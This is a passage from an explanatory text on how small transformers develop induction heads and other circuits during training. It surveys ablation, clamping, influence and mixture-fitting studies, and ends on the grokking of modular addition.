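On nested brackets, interrupting the path from the first-layer heads to head 1:5 began to raise the loss at about the time when the LLC estimates had suggested a change of role, and this effect lasted. On single brackets, interrupting the path also raised the loss during LM4, but it had little effect by the end of LM5. Removing 1:5 altogether still raised the loss sharply on both kinds of bracket, so by then 1:5 was closing single brackets mostly without the first-layer heads. The LLC curve has no boundary at the point where the path lost most of its effect on single brackets.

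The test shows that the first-layer multigram heads as a group feed into 1:5, but it does not isolate head 0:7. That head's part in the circuit is inferred from its ablation results and the group result together. Patching 0:7 alone into 1:5 would test the inference directly. The composition scores provide some further support. Scores between first-layer and second-layer multigram heads fell during LM2 and rose together from LM4, while the multigram heads' scores with the induction heads began to fall.

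### Heads that change roles between steps 8,500 and 50,000

Wang and colleagues repeated the head-by-head ablation analysis at step 8,500, the end of LM3, and found that several heads were doing something different from what they did at the end of training.

| Head | At step 8,500 | At step 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0:7 | Completes words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions", and "than" in comparisons | Helps to close brackets and quotation marks |
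| 0:0 | Predicts "ago" after spans of time; spreads its attention over earlier spaces | Predicts other n-grams, and "ago" only inside words such as "Santiago" |
| 1:0 | No apparent part in predicting "ago" | Predicts "ago" after spans of time |
| 0:1 and 0:4 | Predict simple n-grams | Attend to the previous token |

The prediction of "years ago" moved from the first layer to the second, and the completion of "than" in comparisons moved from head 0:7 to head 1:1. Both are cases of turnover. Training repurposed head 0:7 and the two previous-token heads. The two induction heads also helped predict simple sequences at step 8,500. The induction circuit can therefore be a new route even though training built it largely from heads that already served other functions.

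A head that gains a new function may still keep its old one. The analysis lists only the 1,000 tokens whose loss rises most when a head is removed. Suppose that removing 0:7 raises the loss on "Fitzgerald" by 1 nat at both checkpoints, while its effect on closing brackets grows from nothing to 3 nats. "Fitzgerald" could then drop off the list even though the head predicts it as well as before. The falling LLCs relative to the one-layer model are some evidence that the first-layer heads did lose simple sequences. The evidence is stronger for "ago" than for "Fitzgerald", because another head was shown to take over predicting "ago". Testing 0:7 on the same set of trigrams at both checkpoints would have settled whether it lost its old function.

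Two checkpoints 41,500 steps apart cannot show when the roles changed, but other results show that some of the change happened after the last boundary. The path into 1:5 for single brackets lost its effect in LM5. The composition scores between the current-token head and the second-layer multigram heads rose steeply towards the end of LM4 and fell just as steeply early in LM5, so the rise and fall span the boundary at step 17,000.

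Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe LM5 as the stage in which the model converges, and Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in it. The choice of measures explains much of this. If a different head takes over "years ago", the n-gram score can stay the same because the model still predicts the words. The previous-token and prefix-matching scores would also miss the change because they don't involve those heads, and none of the seven measures tracks brackets.

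The Hessian trace kept rising after LM4 while the LLC largely stopped rising. This would happen if existing routes were growing stronger, which may be part of what happened in LM5. This strengthening can't be separated from the other changes using the trace alone, and neither study followed individual routes closely enough in LM5 to show how much of the remaining 0.34 nats came from each kind of change.

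These results come from one small network without MLPs, which in larger models store many of the common sequences. Wang and colleagues analysed the changing roles in detail in only one training run. For the other three, they mainly compared LLC curves and final head types. Whether "ago" moves to the second layer in every run is unknown, but Xu's ablations of Pythia 1B showed that turnover also occurs in a much larger model.

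## How gradual parts produce the sudden arrival of induction heads

In the small language model, the induction circuit formed over thousands of steps in stages LM3 and LM4. Its arrival looks more abrupt in the 34 transformers that Olsson and colleagues studied. Loss normally falls more and more slowly during training, and it does so in these models except at one small bump. The one-layer model has no bump, and the loss curves of the small deeper models first diverge from its curve at theirs. More than 75% of the final gain from context forms during the bump, which in large models comes about 1 to 2% of the way through training.

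To test whether induction heads cause the gain, Olsson and colleagues used their altered architecture, in which a single layer can shift the keys. With this change, one-layer models showed the gain, and models with two or more layers showed it earlier than usual. In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the gain, from the start of the window to the end of training.

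The evidence is weaker for large models, where Olsson and colleagues had no ablations and only about 15 checkpoints. They also suggest that the timing may instead reflect the network learning to combine its layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. Still, the altered architecture shows that the arrival of induction heads depends on how much of the circuit the network has to learn, and a short calculation explains why.

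### The arithmetic of a product

Suppose copying requires two working parts, such as a previous-token head of strength a and an induction head of strength b. The output is ab, the target is 1, and the loss is (1 − ab)²/2. As in the simplified balance-scale network, how fast each part learns depends on the other's strength. Gradient descent changes a at the rate b(1 − ab) and b at the rate a(1 − ab). In the table, both strengths start at 0.01. The last column shows the output when b is 1 from the beginning and only a has to learn.

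| Time | Each strength | Output ab | Loss | Output if b is always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.500 | 0.01 |
| 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.490 | 0.90 |
| 3.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.97 |
| 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.99 |
| 5.7 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 1.00 |

Early on, each strength grows at a nearly constant proportional rate, multiplying by ten every 2.3 units of time. The first tenfold increase barely lowers the loss, because producing 1% of the target output is almost as bad as producing none. The next tenfold increase brings the loss down to about a quarter of its starting value and then almost to zero. Nothing new happens to either part when the drop begins. If b is in place from the start, there is no plateau, because a approaches its target quickly at first and then more slowly.

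With three parts multiplied together, all starting at 0.01, the output reaches 10% at time 98 and 90% at time 100. The rise takes about as long as with two parts, but the wait before it is more than twenty times longer, so on a plot of the whole run the output would seem to rise all at once.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* credits Jermyn and Shlegeris (2022) with the argument that S-shaped loss curves often come from several interacting components. Attention heads are a natural example because a head is useful only if its queries, keys, values and output all work.

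### The dispute over discrete stages

Critics of the discrete-stage reading have applied this argument to the small language model of Hoogland and colleagues. On their account, each ability depends on components that the network must learn first. Predicting common n-grams requires information about position, and induction requires attention to the previous token. The loss curve bends when a missing component becomes good enough, so the apparent stages are only roughly distinct. The critics also object to the term "phase transition", which in physics refers to a change in the minima of an energy function, because an S-shaped curve does not establish such a change.

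They add that these changes are less sudden on a logarithmic time axis, where by one rough estimate every known case takes up more than 5% of training. In the two-part example, if training lasts 100 units, the rise from 10% to 90% takes up 2.2% of a linear axis, 7% of a logarithmic axis that starts at 0.1, and 4% of one that starts at 0.001. A logarithmic axis also compresses late changes as much as it stretches early ones, so neither axis measures suddenness neutrally.

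The reply comes from developmental interpretability, a research programme that uses tools such as the LLC to look for stages in training. Its proponents accept that these S-curves are transitions in the training path, which moves from near one point with zero gradient to near another. They argue that a Bayesian transition can underlie such a move, provided that the later solution has a higher LLC as well as a lower loss, as in the earlier free-energy example. Researchers can check this condition by estimating the LLC at both points. When they made this argument, the proponents conceded that nobody had established such transitions in networks of realistic size.

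The condition is informative because some sudden changes don't meet it. For the chain of two weights, the exact LLC calculated earlier is 1/2 both before and after learning. There is therefore no tradeoff between loss and LLC, and the learned solution is better at practically any sample size, yet the loss still drops abruptly. In the linear network with 32 weights, learning the first direction raises the LLC from 6 to 7, so the condition holds. Both accounts can be true of the same network, but neither determines whether the route had a measurable effect before the drop.

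### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

The product example implies that the plateau should vanish if all but one of the parts are in place from the start. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* reports a test of this in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Each input shows two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character of the same class as one of the first two. The network has to give the label that followed the earlier character of that class. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so memorizing them doesn't help.

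Without any intervention, the loss stays at 0.69 nats, the logarithm of 2, for a long time. The network has learned to choose between the two labels in the input, so it is right half the time instead of one time in five. Then the loss drops suddenly, and accuracy reaches 99.99%.

To find what caused the drop, the researchers kept only one head in the second layer. Throughout training, they clamped parts of the circuit to ideal activations and let gradients train the rest.

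| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| Everything the first layer does | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
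| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth |

The researchers concluded that three parts interact: the first layer's work, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label. Earlier work had concentrated on the first two and often assumed that copying was easy. A further experiment supports this division. Adding more classes of character to the data slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding more labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the drop in the full network.

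Clamping lets each part learn while the others already work perfectly, and it shows that no part has a hidden threshold of its own. The long plateau must therefore come from the parts' dependence on each other. This doesn't mean that each part grows smoothly in an ordinary run, where even the strengths in the two-part example follow S-curves.

In the second row of the table, perfect attention to the previous token barely changed the course of the loss. A boundary placed where previous-token attention matures, such as the one at the end of LM3, would therefore be a poor estimate of when the network can copy.

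An earlier mechanism also faded during the drop. The first-layer heads lowered the loss directly at early checkpoints, but by the time the induction circuit was complete, removing their direct contribution reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

### Nineteen quantities, three of which suffice

A simpler version of the problem allows a proof. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* studies a transformer with two layers and one head in each. The transformer is given N pairs of items and labels, followed by one of the items, and has to output that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors. The design keeps each layer's output separate instead of adding it all together.

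The model has 28D² weights, where D is the length of an item vector, so it has 280,000 weights when D is 100. The researchers proved that if all the weights start at zero, and each step uses the average over the whole data distribution, training can change only 19 combinations of them. The proof uses the symmetry of the data distribution, which stays the same when all the items and labels are rotated. The average gradient must therefore also stay the same under the rotation, and only a few patterns of weights have that property.

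In practice, three of the 19 quantities grew large:

- **α** makes each label attend to the item before it.
- **β** makes the final item attend to the label whose record matches it.
- **γ** sends the label that β found to the output.

When only the three parts of the circuit could change, the loss followed nearly the same course and fell slightly sooner. Changes in those parts are therefore enough to produce the plateau and drop.

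They also proved that the three always pass a strength of 1/2 in the order γ, β, α. The proof relies on further simplifying assumptions, such as that the final item always comes from the last pair. Before training, the attention layers spread their attention evenly over the context, and the resulting average includes the correct label with a weight of about 1/N, where N is the number of pairs. That is enough signal for γ to learn. Next, β learns from an even weaker signal, because the untrained first layer mixes a little of each item into the position of its label. Once those two are working, α has a strong gradient and grows quickly. In long contexts, the time until all three are in place grows roughly with the square of N.

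Attention to the previous token thus develops last here, whereas in the small language model it developed before the induction heads. This is probably because attending to the previous token is useful by itself in ordinary text, where it helps predict common n-grams, but not in this task. The order in which the parts mature is therefore a weak guide to when the whole circuit begins to work.

The untrained attention pattern gives the same small weight to every label, including the right one. Like the weak random paths in any untrained network, this does not yet amount to copying.

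In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to tasks whose answer depends on a few short blocks of tokens in the context, such as copying or following a chain of several associations. They proved that a model whose weights start within a certain small set of combinations never leaves it. They showed only experimentally that models starting elsewhere move towards this set.

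Some of these tasks can be solved by several circuits, and the starting weights determined which one formed. Sharp boundaries separated the starting weights that led to one circuit from those that led to another. Two runs with almost the same starting weights can therefore end with different circuits, even though the weights change smoothly throughout both.

### Progress that the loss does not show

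If the parts improve during a plateau, their improvement should be measurable. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) reports such measurements for a different task. A one-layer transformer receives 16 numbers and has to output the first one, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair, with 17 subtracted if the sum reaches 17. The correct solution attends to one particular number or pair at each step, so Gopalani and Hu could measure the share of attention on the right positions.

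That share rose gradually over training, from near 0 to about 0.8. Between steps 50 and 150 it increased noticeably while the loss barely moved. The network also soon learned to copy the first number, the easy part of the task, and for a while it repeated a single token in most of the remaining positions.

Interventions show that this relationship is causal. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by ten from the start of training shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. Starting with the attention weights and embeddings of a trained network removed the plateau almost completely. Starting with the trained MLP, or with the trained embeddings alone, did not, so the slow part of training in this network is learning which positions to attend to.

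Gopalani and Hu saw the sudden drop using attention without the usual exponential weighting, so that weighting cannot be the cause. They saw similar curves with ordinary attention. They do not explain why attention is slow to learn. Their network saw fresh examples at every step, unlike in grokking, where a network makes hidden progress while training repeatedly on a fixed set. Their task has no induction heads, so the result supports the general argument about plateaus more than any claim about copying.

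### Which examples matter, and when

A sudden arrival might also have an external cause, such as a batch of unusually helpful text. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for such a cause in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how a result, usually the loss on some test text, would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Instead of the loss, they used a measure of how well a particular head does its job, and they considered only that head's weights.

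They then checked the estimates by retraining. Leaving out the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the induction heads, and repeating those examples made the heads form earlier. Doing the same with randomly chosen examples had little effect. The influential examples were full of repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX and strings like "AczgAczgAczg", which copying helps to predict.

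These examples were spread evenly over the stretch of training that Chen and colleagues analysed, even though the induction score jumped within it. The researchers also moved influential examples from earlier and later steps into steps 1,400 to 1,500, when the heads were forming, and examples from every period worked better than random ones. The jump did not depend on a special batch of text, since the score kept rising even when they randomly discarded 95% of the examples in the window.

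Chen and colleagues infer that evidence accumulates until it reaches a critical threshold. In the product example, the output rises just as abruptly without a threshold, even though a and b are trained on a constant supply of identical examples. Chen and colleagues' other results also fit this simpler account. Models trained with the helpful examples removed eventually reached similar scores, as they would if the examples affected only the speed of learning.

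In these experiments, the gain from context rose and fell with the induction score. This evidence from training adds to the evidence from ablations by Olsson and colleagues. The repetitive text might also have helped the models use context in other ways, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such a hidden common cause is possible.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, found that timing does matter in another sense. They disturb the weights around a checkpoint, much as in an LLC estimate, and record whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together. If the losses do, training on one example should help with the other. The public checkpoints of Pythia-14M were too far apart to show the change clearly, so the researchers trained a new copy and saved it every 100 steps over the first 20,000 steps. They tested it on random sequences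 whose second half repeats the first.

The influence between repeated halves of different sequences rose sharply, peaked and then levelled off. The sequences had no tokens in common, so the repetition itself connected them. Influence involving the unrepeated halves stayed low. The induction score of the relevant heads began to rise just before the influence between repeated halves did.

Lee and colleagues had predicted peaks of this kind from the Bayesian theory of transitions. When the probability is evenly divided between an old and a new solution, the losses of examples on which the two disagree vary together. But the product example also produces a peak. If small random disturbances hit a and b equally, the covariance between the losses of two copying examples is proportional to ab(1 − ab)². This is almost zero at the start, greatest when the output is a third of its target, and zero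 at the end. A peak in influence could therefore come from either a switch between two solutions or the smooth growth of one route.

Their other experiment is harder to explain with the product alone. In a transformer with three million parameters, they weighted the loss on induction-pattern tokens four times as heavily for 500 steps and varied when those steps occurred. Without this change, induction heads formed at about step 7,000.

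| When induction tokens counted more | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Before about step 1,500 | Later or unstable formation |
| Steps 2,000 to 2,500 | Little change |
| Steps 4,000 to 5,500, in separate runs | Faster formation, as early as step 5,000 |

In the product example, counting the loss four times as heavily for half a unit of time always brings the arrival forward by 1.5 units, whether this is done early or late, because it only speeds up the same path. The early delays in the real network must come from something the example omits. Interference between copying and other abilities the network was learning at the time may plausibly be the cause, and the influence measure did suggest interference in that period. All the runs shared the same starting weights and data order, so they differed only in timing, but another starting point might move the windows.

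The two studies of training data are compatible. Chen and colleagues varied which examples the network saw in a fixed period, while Lee and colleagues varied when similar examples were given more weight. An example from any stage can contain useful repetition, but how well the network can learn from it depends on which of its parts already work.

### Sudden without being new

In the two-part example, ablating a at the start changes the output by 0.0001, or 0.01% of the final effect. By any cutoff between 1% and 30%, the route counts as a new computation by the end, although a and b were present throughout and neither appeared abruptly. The same is probably true of the induction circuits here. During its plateau, the network trained on handwritten characters could do no better than guess between the two labels, and afterwards it was almost always right. Copying was new as a working route,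 though its parts had been improving for a long time.

Now suppose that both strengths start at 0.32, so that the output starts at 0.1. With a cutoff of 5%, the route already exists, and training only strengthens it. Its curve is the same as the one in the table from time 3.5 onwards, including the rise to 90% in 2.2 units of time. A researcher who saw only the steep part could not tell whether training had created the route or only strengthened it.

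A long plateau before the rise does not prove that the route began from nothing, because the plateau's length depends on the number of parts, their starting strengths, the length of the context and the mix of training data. For induction heads, the evidence that copying is new comes from what the networks could not do before the drop, and the abruptness of the drop adds very little.

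## Coexisting strategies in models trained on Markov chains

Nobody knows the best possible prediction for ordinary text, so researchers have to infer a language model's strategy from indirect scores. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training small transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for each symbol depend only on the symbol before it. They used a new chain for each training sequence, so the network could not memorize the chains and had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

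If every set of probabilities is equally likely in advance, a nearly ideal estimate of the chance that symbol j follows symbol i is

(c + 1) / (n + k)

where c is the number of times j has followed i so far, n is the number of times any symbol has followed i, and k is the number of symbols. These counts come from the current sequence. The bigram statistics of a language model, by contrast, come from all its training data and are stored in its weights.

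Suppose there are three symbols and the sequence so far is A B A B C A B A C A B A. Three simple strategies predict the next symbol as follows.

| Strategy | What it uses | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Unigram | How often each symbol has occurred (6, 4 and 2 times) | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Bigram | What has followed A (B four times, C once) | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.250 |

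The unigram strategy makes A the most likely next symbol, although A has never followed A.

### Distance to each strategy during training

Edelman and colleagues compared the network's predictions with each strategy's predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when two distributions p and q are identical and grows as they become more different. Their main network had two attention layers and no MLPs. Its loss dropped quickly to the level of the unigram strategy, barely moved for a long time, and then dropped quickly again to nearly the best possible value.

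The network's predictions started out uniform. During the first drop, their divergence from both the unigram and the bigram strategy fell, and the unigram divergence ended up much lower. Around the second drop, the bigram divergence fell further while the unigram divergence rose. A one-layer network never showed the second drop. When each symbol depended on the previous two, a larger network went through four stages, from uniform to trigram predictions.

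On average, unigram predictions are closer to the bigram strategy than uniform predictions are. A network that only counted symbols would therefore also show the early fall in the bigram divergence, so the fall does not mean that the network had begun to count transitions.

Attention was uniform at first. By the end, the first layer attended to the previous token and the second layer attended to every token that had followed an earlier copy of the current one. Together, the two layers form an induction circuit that counts all earlier matches. Shortly before the second drop, the first layer had begun to attend more to tokens an odd number of positions back, although only the previous token is useful. Edelman and colleagues had derived this pattern from a simplified model before they found it in transformers, so it is good evidence that the circuit was already forming on the plateau.

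The unigram stage does not seem to help the network reach the bigram strategy. A network trained on chains whose symbol frequencies carried no information learned much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

### Why training stalls at shorter n-grams

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) explains the plateaus by showing that the gradient almost vanishes there. The gradient for each weight is the network's error multiplied by the weight's effect on the (log) prediction, averaged over the data. Suppose there are two symbols, A and B, and B follows A 80% of the time and follows itself 20% of the time. Both symbols are equally common, so the unigram strategy always gives B a probability of 0.5, which is 0.3 too low after A and 0.3 too high after B. If a weight has the same effect on the prediction in both cases, the two contributions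 to its gradient cancel.

This happens while the network ignores the current symbol. The weights that could bring the symbol into the calculation also receive no gradient, because each depends on another part of the network that is still inactive. Similarly, when two weights are multiplied together and both start at zero, neither receives a gradient.

Varre and colleagues proved the general result for a simplified two-layer transformer. At weight settings that implement any shorter n-gram strategy, the gradient approaches zero as the sequences get longer and the attention weights get larger. The sequences must be long because counts from a short one only approximate the true probabilities. The proof shows that such settings exist, but not how training reaches or leaves them, or how long it stays there.

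In their experiment, the next symbol depended on the previous two, and the first layer had two heads. Both heads attended to the previous token on the plateau before the last drop in loss. One then shifted to the token two positions back, and the network began to make trigram predictions. In that run, the new computation came from repurposing a redundant head.

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, saw the same division of labour develop in a network with one attention layer. They used a single fixed chain in which the next token depended on the previous 12 positions, split into three groups of four that differed in influence. By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most influential group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head covered a different group. When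 the heads were initialised identically, the network learned only the most influential group.

The KL curves in this experiment have the same shape as those of Edelman and colleagues. The divergence from a predictor that uses only the first group falls and then rises. It rises because the network adds the other groups while still using the first. A rising divergence from an earlier strategy can therefore mean either that the network dropped the strategy or that it built on it.

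*How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, E and colleagues, 2024) analyses theoretically a transition from a 4-gram mechanism to an induction head. The network has to produce two numbers, the value of the token two positions before the current one (a very simple 4-gram rule) and the output of an induction head. The researchers train the first layer until it attends to the previous token, then train two second-layer heads, one for each number.

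They proved that the 4-gram part of the loss falls to 1% of its starting value while at least 99% of the induction part remains. The induction part then stays on a plateau whose length is proportional to

(1 + α)² · L · log(1/σ) / w²

where α is the weight of the 4-gram part relative to the induction part, L is the sequence length, σ is the starting size of the weights, and w sets how sharply the target induction head picks out matches. Doubling the sequence length doubles the plateau, and raising α from 1 to 3 makes it four times as long.

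The induction head develops later for two reasons. Its matching depends on the product of two small weights, while the 4-gram head depends on a single position weight that can grow immediately. The induction part also accounts for only a small share of the initial loss. The 4-gram head keeps working to the end, so the "transition" adds a second strategy without replacing the first. However, the researchers assigned the two jobs to separate heads in advance, so the result can't show that a network would separate them by itself.

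### A weighted mixture of four algorithms

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) describe the network as a blend of strategies, much as Siegler's overlapping waves theory describes a child. They trained two-layer transformers on fixed sets of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains, each with ten symbols. Because the same chains recurred during training, memorizing them became useful.

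Two of their four algorithms, unigram inference and bigram inference, work from the counts in the current sequence, as in the table above. The other two, called retrieval, use the sequence to work out which memorized chain produced it. If the current symbol is i, retrieval gives the next symbol j a probability proportional to

Σ pₙ · Lₙ · Tₙ(i, j)

summed over the memorized chains. Here pₙ is how often chain n occurs in training, Tₙ(i, j) is its probability of moving from i to j, and Lₙ measures how well it explains the sequence. Unigram retrieval computes Lₙ by multiplying the chain's long-run frequencies of the symbols seen so far. Bigram retrieval multiplies the chain's probabilities for the transitions seen so far.

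Suppose the network has memorized two equally common chains. Chain P moves forward (A to B, B to C, C to A) with probability 0.7, backward with probability 0.2, and repeats the symbol with probability 0.1. Chain Q swaps the forward and backward probabilities. Both visit all three symbols equally often, so unigram retrieval cannot distinguish them. The example sequence contains seven forward moves and four backward ones, which makes P about 43 times as likely as Q.

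| Algorithm | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Bigram inference | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.250 |
| Unigram retrieval | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Bigram retrieval | 0.100 | 0.689 | 0.211 |

Park and colleagues then fitted four non-negative weights, summing to 1, to make the weighted average of these predictions as close as possible to the network's own. They repeated the fit across training and for different numbers of chains. The remaining error was typically around 0.001, on a scale where the probabilities add up to 1, and about 0.005 where the dominant algorithm was changing. As a check, they added four arbitrary predictors to the mixture, and the fit gave them almost no weight.

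With 64 chains, unigram inference dominated first, then bigram inference. After about 1,000 steps, bigram retrieval slowly took over, because it predicts the training chains better. The network's performance on chains it had never seen then got worse, since retrieval picks a memorized chain even when none fits. Park and colleagues predicted this decline from weights fitted only on the training chains, although they always predicted slightly worse performance than the network achieved. This is strong evidence that the mixture describes the network's behaviour and not just the data used to fit it.

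Under the reweighting interpretation, a stage boundary is the point where one algorithm's weight in the mixture overtakes another's. This point may not be visible in the loss. In one run with 128 chains, performance on the training chains improved smoothly while the weights shifted between algorithms.

### Fit against complexity

The mixture describes which algorithms dominate but not why a network would first learn to generalize if memorizing gives a lower training loss. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the weights as a trade-off between how well an algorithm fits the data and how complex it is. They studied three tasks: linear regression, classification, and a simplified version of Park and colleagues' task in which the order of the symbols doesn't matter. In each, they compared a memorizing predictor M, which assumes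 that the current task is one of those seen in training, with a generalizing predictor G, which allows for any task of the same general kind. The network's prediction should be

s · M + (1 − s) · G, where s = 1/(1 + e^(−η))

η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower M's loss is than G's on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of M and G, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. They fitted α, β and γ to the network's predictions.

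Suppose α is 0.5, γ · ΔL is 0.05 and the complexity term is 5. After 2,500 steps, η is −2.5 and the memorizing predictor has a weight of 0.08. The weight reaches 0.5 after 10,000 steps and 0.92 after 22,500. If the complexity term doubles, the two predictors have equal weight only after 40,000 steps. Training on more tasks makes memorizing more complex, so the network takes disproportionately longer to start memorizing.

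With only these three parameters for 11 training runs, the formula predicted the network's outputs closely. Averaged over many variations of the set-up, it explained 97% of the variance in regression, matched the network's answers 92% of the time in classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the network's outputs on the simplified symbol task. Wurgaft and colleagues leave the extension to all four of Park and colleagues' algorithms for future work.

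The formula can't be used to tell whether a route is new, however, because s is never zero. In the example, the memorizing predictor has a weight of 0.7% before training begins, when the network cannot have memorized anything. Wurgaft and colleagues apply the formula only after the earliest part of training, but even then it treats every change as a shift between two already available predictors. Its success shows that the balance in the outputs changes as the trade-off predicts, and the researchers deliberately did not use the network's weights.

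### One head can produce a mixture

A good fit to the outputs does not show that the network contains separate routes. A single second-layer head could read the 12 symbols of the example, five of which follow an A, and output their weighted frequencies, giving each of those five r times as much attention as each of the other seven. If r is 1, the output is the unigram prediction. If r is very large, the output is close to the frequencies of the symbols that have followed A (B 80% of the time and C 20%), which is the bigram prediction without the added ones. If r is 3.4, the output is 0.250 for A, 0.567 for B and 0.183 for C, exactly halfway between these two predictions.

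This head has only one route, and its attention gets sharper as r grows. A mixture fitted to it would still show two strategies with equal weight, and the weight would move from one to the other as r grew. Switching off the head would remove both apparent strategies.

Fitting the mixture separately for rare and common symbols could distinguish a sharpening head from two separate routes with a fixed balance. The separate routes would keep the same shares, but with r still at 3.4, the sharpening head's bigram share would fall from 50% to 17% if only one of the 12 symbols followed the current one. A single set of weights would therefore fit the sharpening head imperfectly in the middle of the change. Park and colleagues found their largest errors there, though other departures from a simple mixture could also cause them.

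Park and colleagues did look inside their networks. In a version with one head per layer, trained on 64 chains, they found these attention patterns:

| Dominant algorithm | First layer attends to | Second layer attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference (step 189) | Most earlier tokens | Most earlier tokens |
| Bigram inference (step 855) | The previous token | Tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one |
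| Bigram retrieval (end of training) | The previous token and partly the current one | All tokens about equally |

The induction pattern had disappeared by the end of training, which would not be expected if its weight in a mixture had only shrunk. This looks more like removal or repurposing than reweighting. It isn't conclusive, because the second layer could still be passing transition counts to the next MLP, and the network could in principle compute the bigram prediction from them. During the transition between algorithms, the attention pattern closely matched a blend of the patterns before and after, which fits one head changing gradually at least as well as it fits two separate routes.

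They also tried to reconstruct the memorized chains from individual neurons in the last MLP. With 4 chains, the average divergence between a chain's true probabilities and the best-matching neurons was 0.09 for training chains and 0.17 for new ones, which is clear evidence of memorization. With 64 chains the figures were 0.11 and 0.13, so the evidence is weak in the setting where retrieval slowly replaces inference. The model may spread larger sets of chains across many neurons, which this test would miss.

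These tests are correlational, and Park and colleagues say that causal experiments are still needed. They leave open whether the bigram inference circuit remains in the model, unused, after retrieval takes over, and suggest ablating retrieval to see whether inference reappears.

### Strategies that share parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, ran causal tests on a similar change, though not with Markov chains. Their two-layer transformer did the same kind of task as the network in the clamping experiments, labelling a third image of a handwritten character after seeing two with their labels. Unlike in those experiments, each of the 12,800 classes kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label of the matching image, as an induction circuit does, or remember the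 class's label and pick it out from the two shown.

To see which strategy the network relied on, the researchers swapped the two labels in test inputs. A network that copies would give the swapped label, and one that remembers would give the original. Copying dominated early, the two strategies were evenly balanced for a while, and remembering dominated in the end. The strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. Judged by the outputs alone, this is another case of reweighting.

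The two strategies shared the network's second layer, whose heads attended to one of the labels and copied it to the output throughout. The first layer's heads initially attended to the previous token, which attached each image to the label after it, so that the second layer could find the label whose image matched. Later they attended to the current token instead, and the second layer found the label it associated with the class. The first layer in Park and colleagues' network also began to attend to the current token as inference gave way to retrieval.

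By exchanging weights between checkpoints, Singh and colleagues found strong evidence that repurposing the first-layer heads drove the change of strategy. Replacing the second layer with its final version barely changed the network's behaviour at any checkpoint after the circuit had first formed. When they held the first layer fixed at a given checkpoint, the network's behaviour stopped changing from then on.

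The researchers call the relationship "coopetition", a blend of cooperation and competition. Copying could not develop quickly on its own in this task. It emerged because the slower strategy was helping to train the second layer, which both needed. The two then competed for the first layer. When the researchers made the third image identical to one of the first two, remembering lost its long-run advantage and copying persisted.

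Ablating the second-layer heads would damage the network's performance before and after the change, so a researcher who ran only that test could conclude that the network had used the same strategy throughout.

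## Delayed generalization in modular addition

The networks trained on 64 Markov chains learned a general method first and later drifted towards memorized chains. By contrast, other small networks fit their training examples quickly, fail on unseen examples for a long time, and then improve on them abruptly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named this pattern in *Grokking*. In their best-known example, a transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of all possible problems. It got nearly all of the training problems right within 1,000 steps, but needed close to a million steps to do as well on the other half.

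Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how such a network computes its answers in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The task was addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around as on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the other 70% were the test set. Each step used all the training pairs and applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly.

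### The algorithm in the weights

The trained network represents numbers as positions on a circle. At frequency k, the number a is k·a/113 of the way round, ignoring whole turns. At frequency 14, 100 is at 44/113 of a turn and 50 is at 22/113. Adding the two angles gives 66/113, which is the position of 37, or 150 mod 113.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine. Its attention heads and MLP combine them with the identity

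cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

and the matching one for the sine. The output layer then gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is correct.

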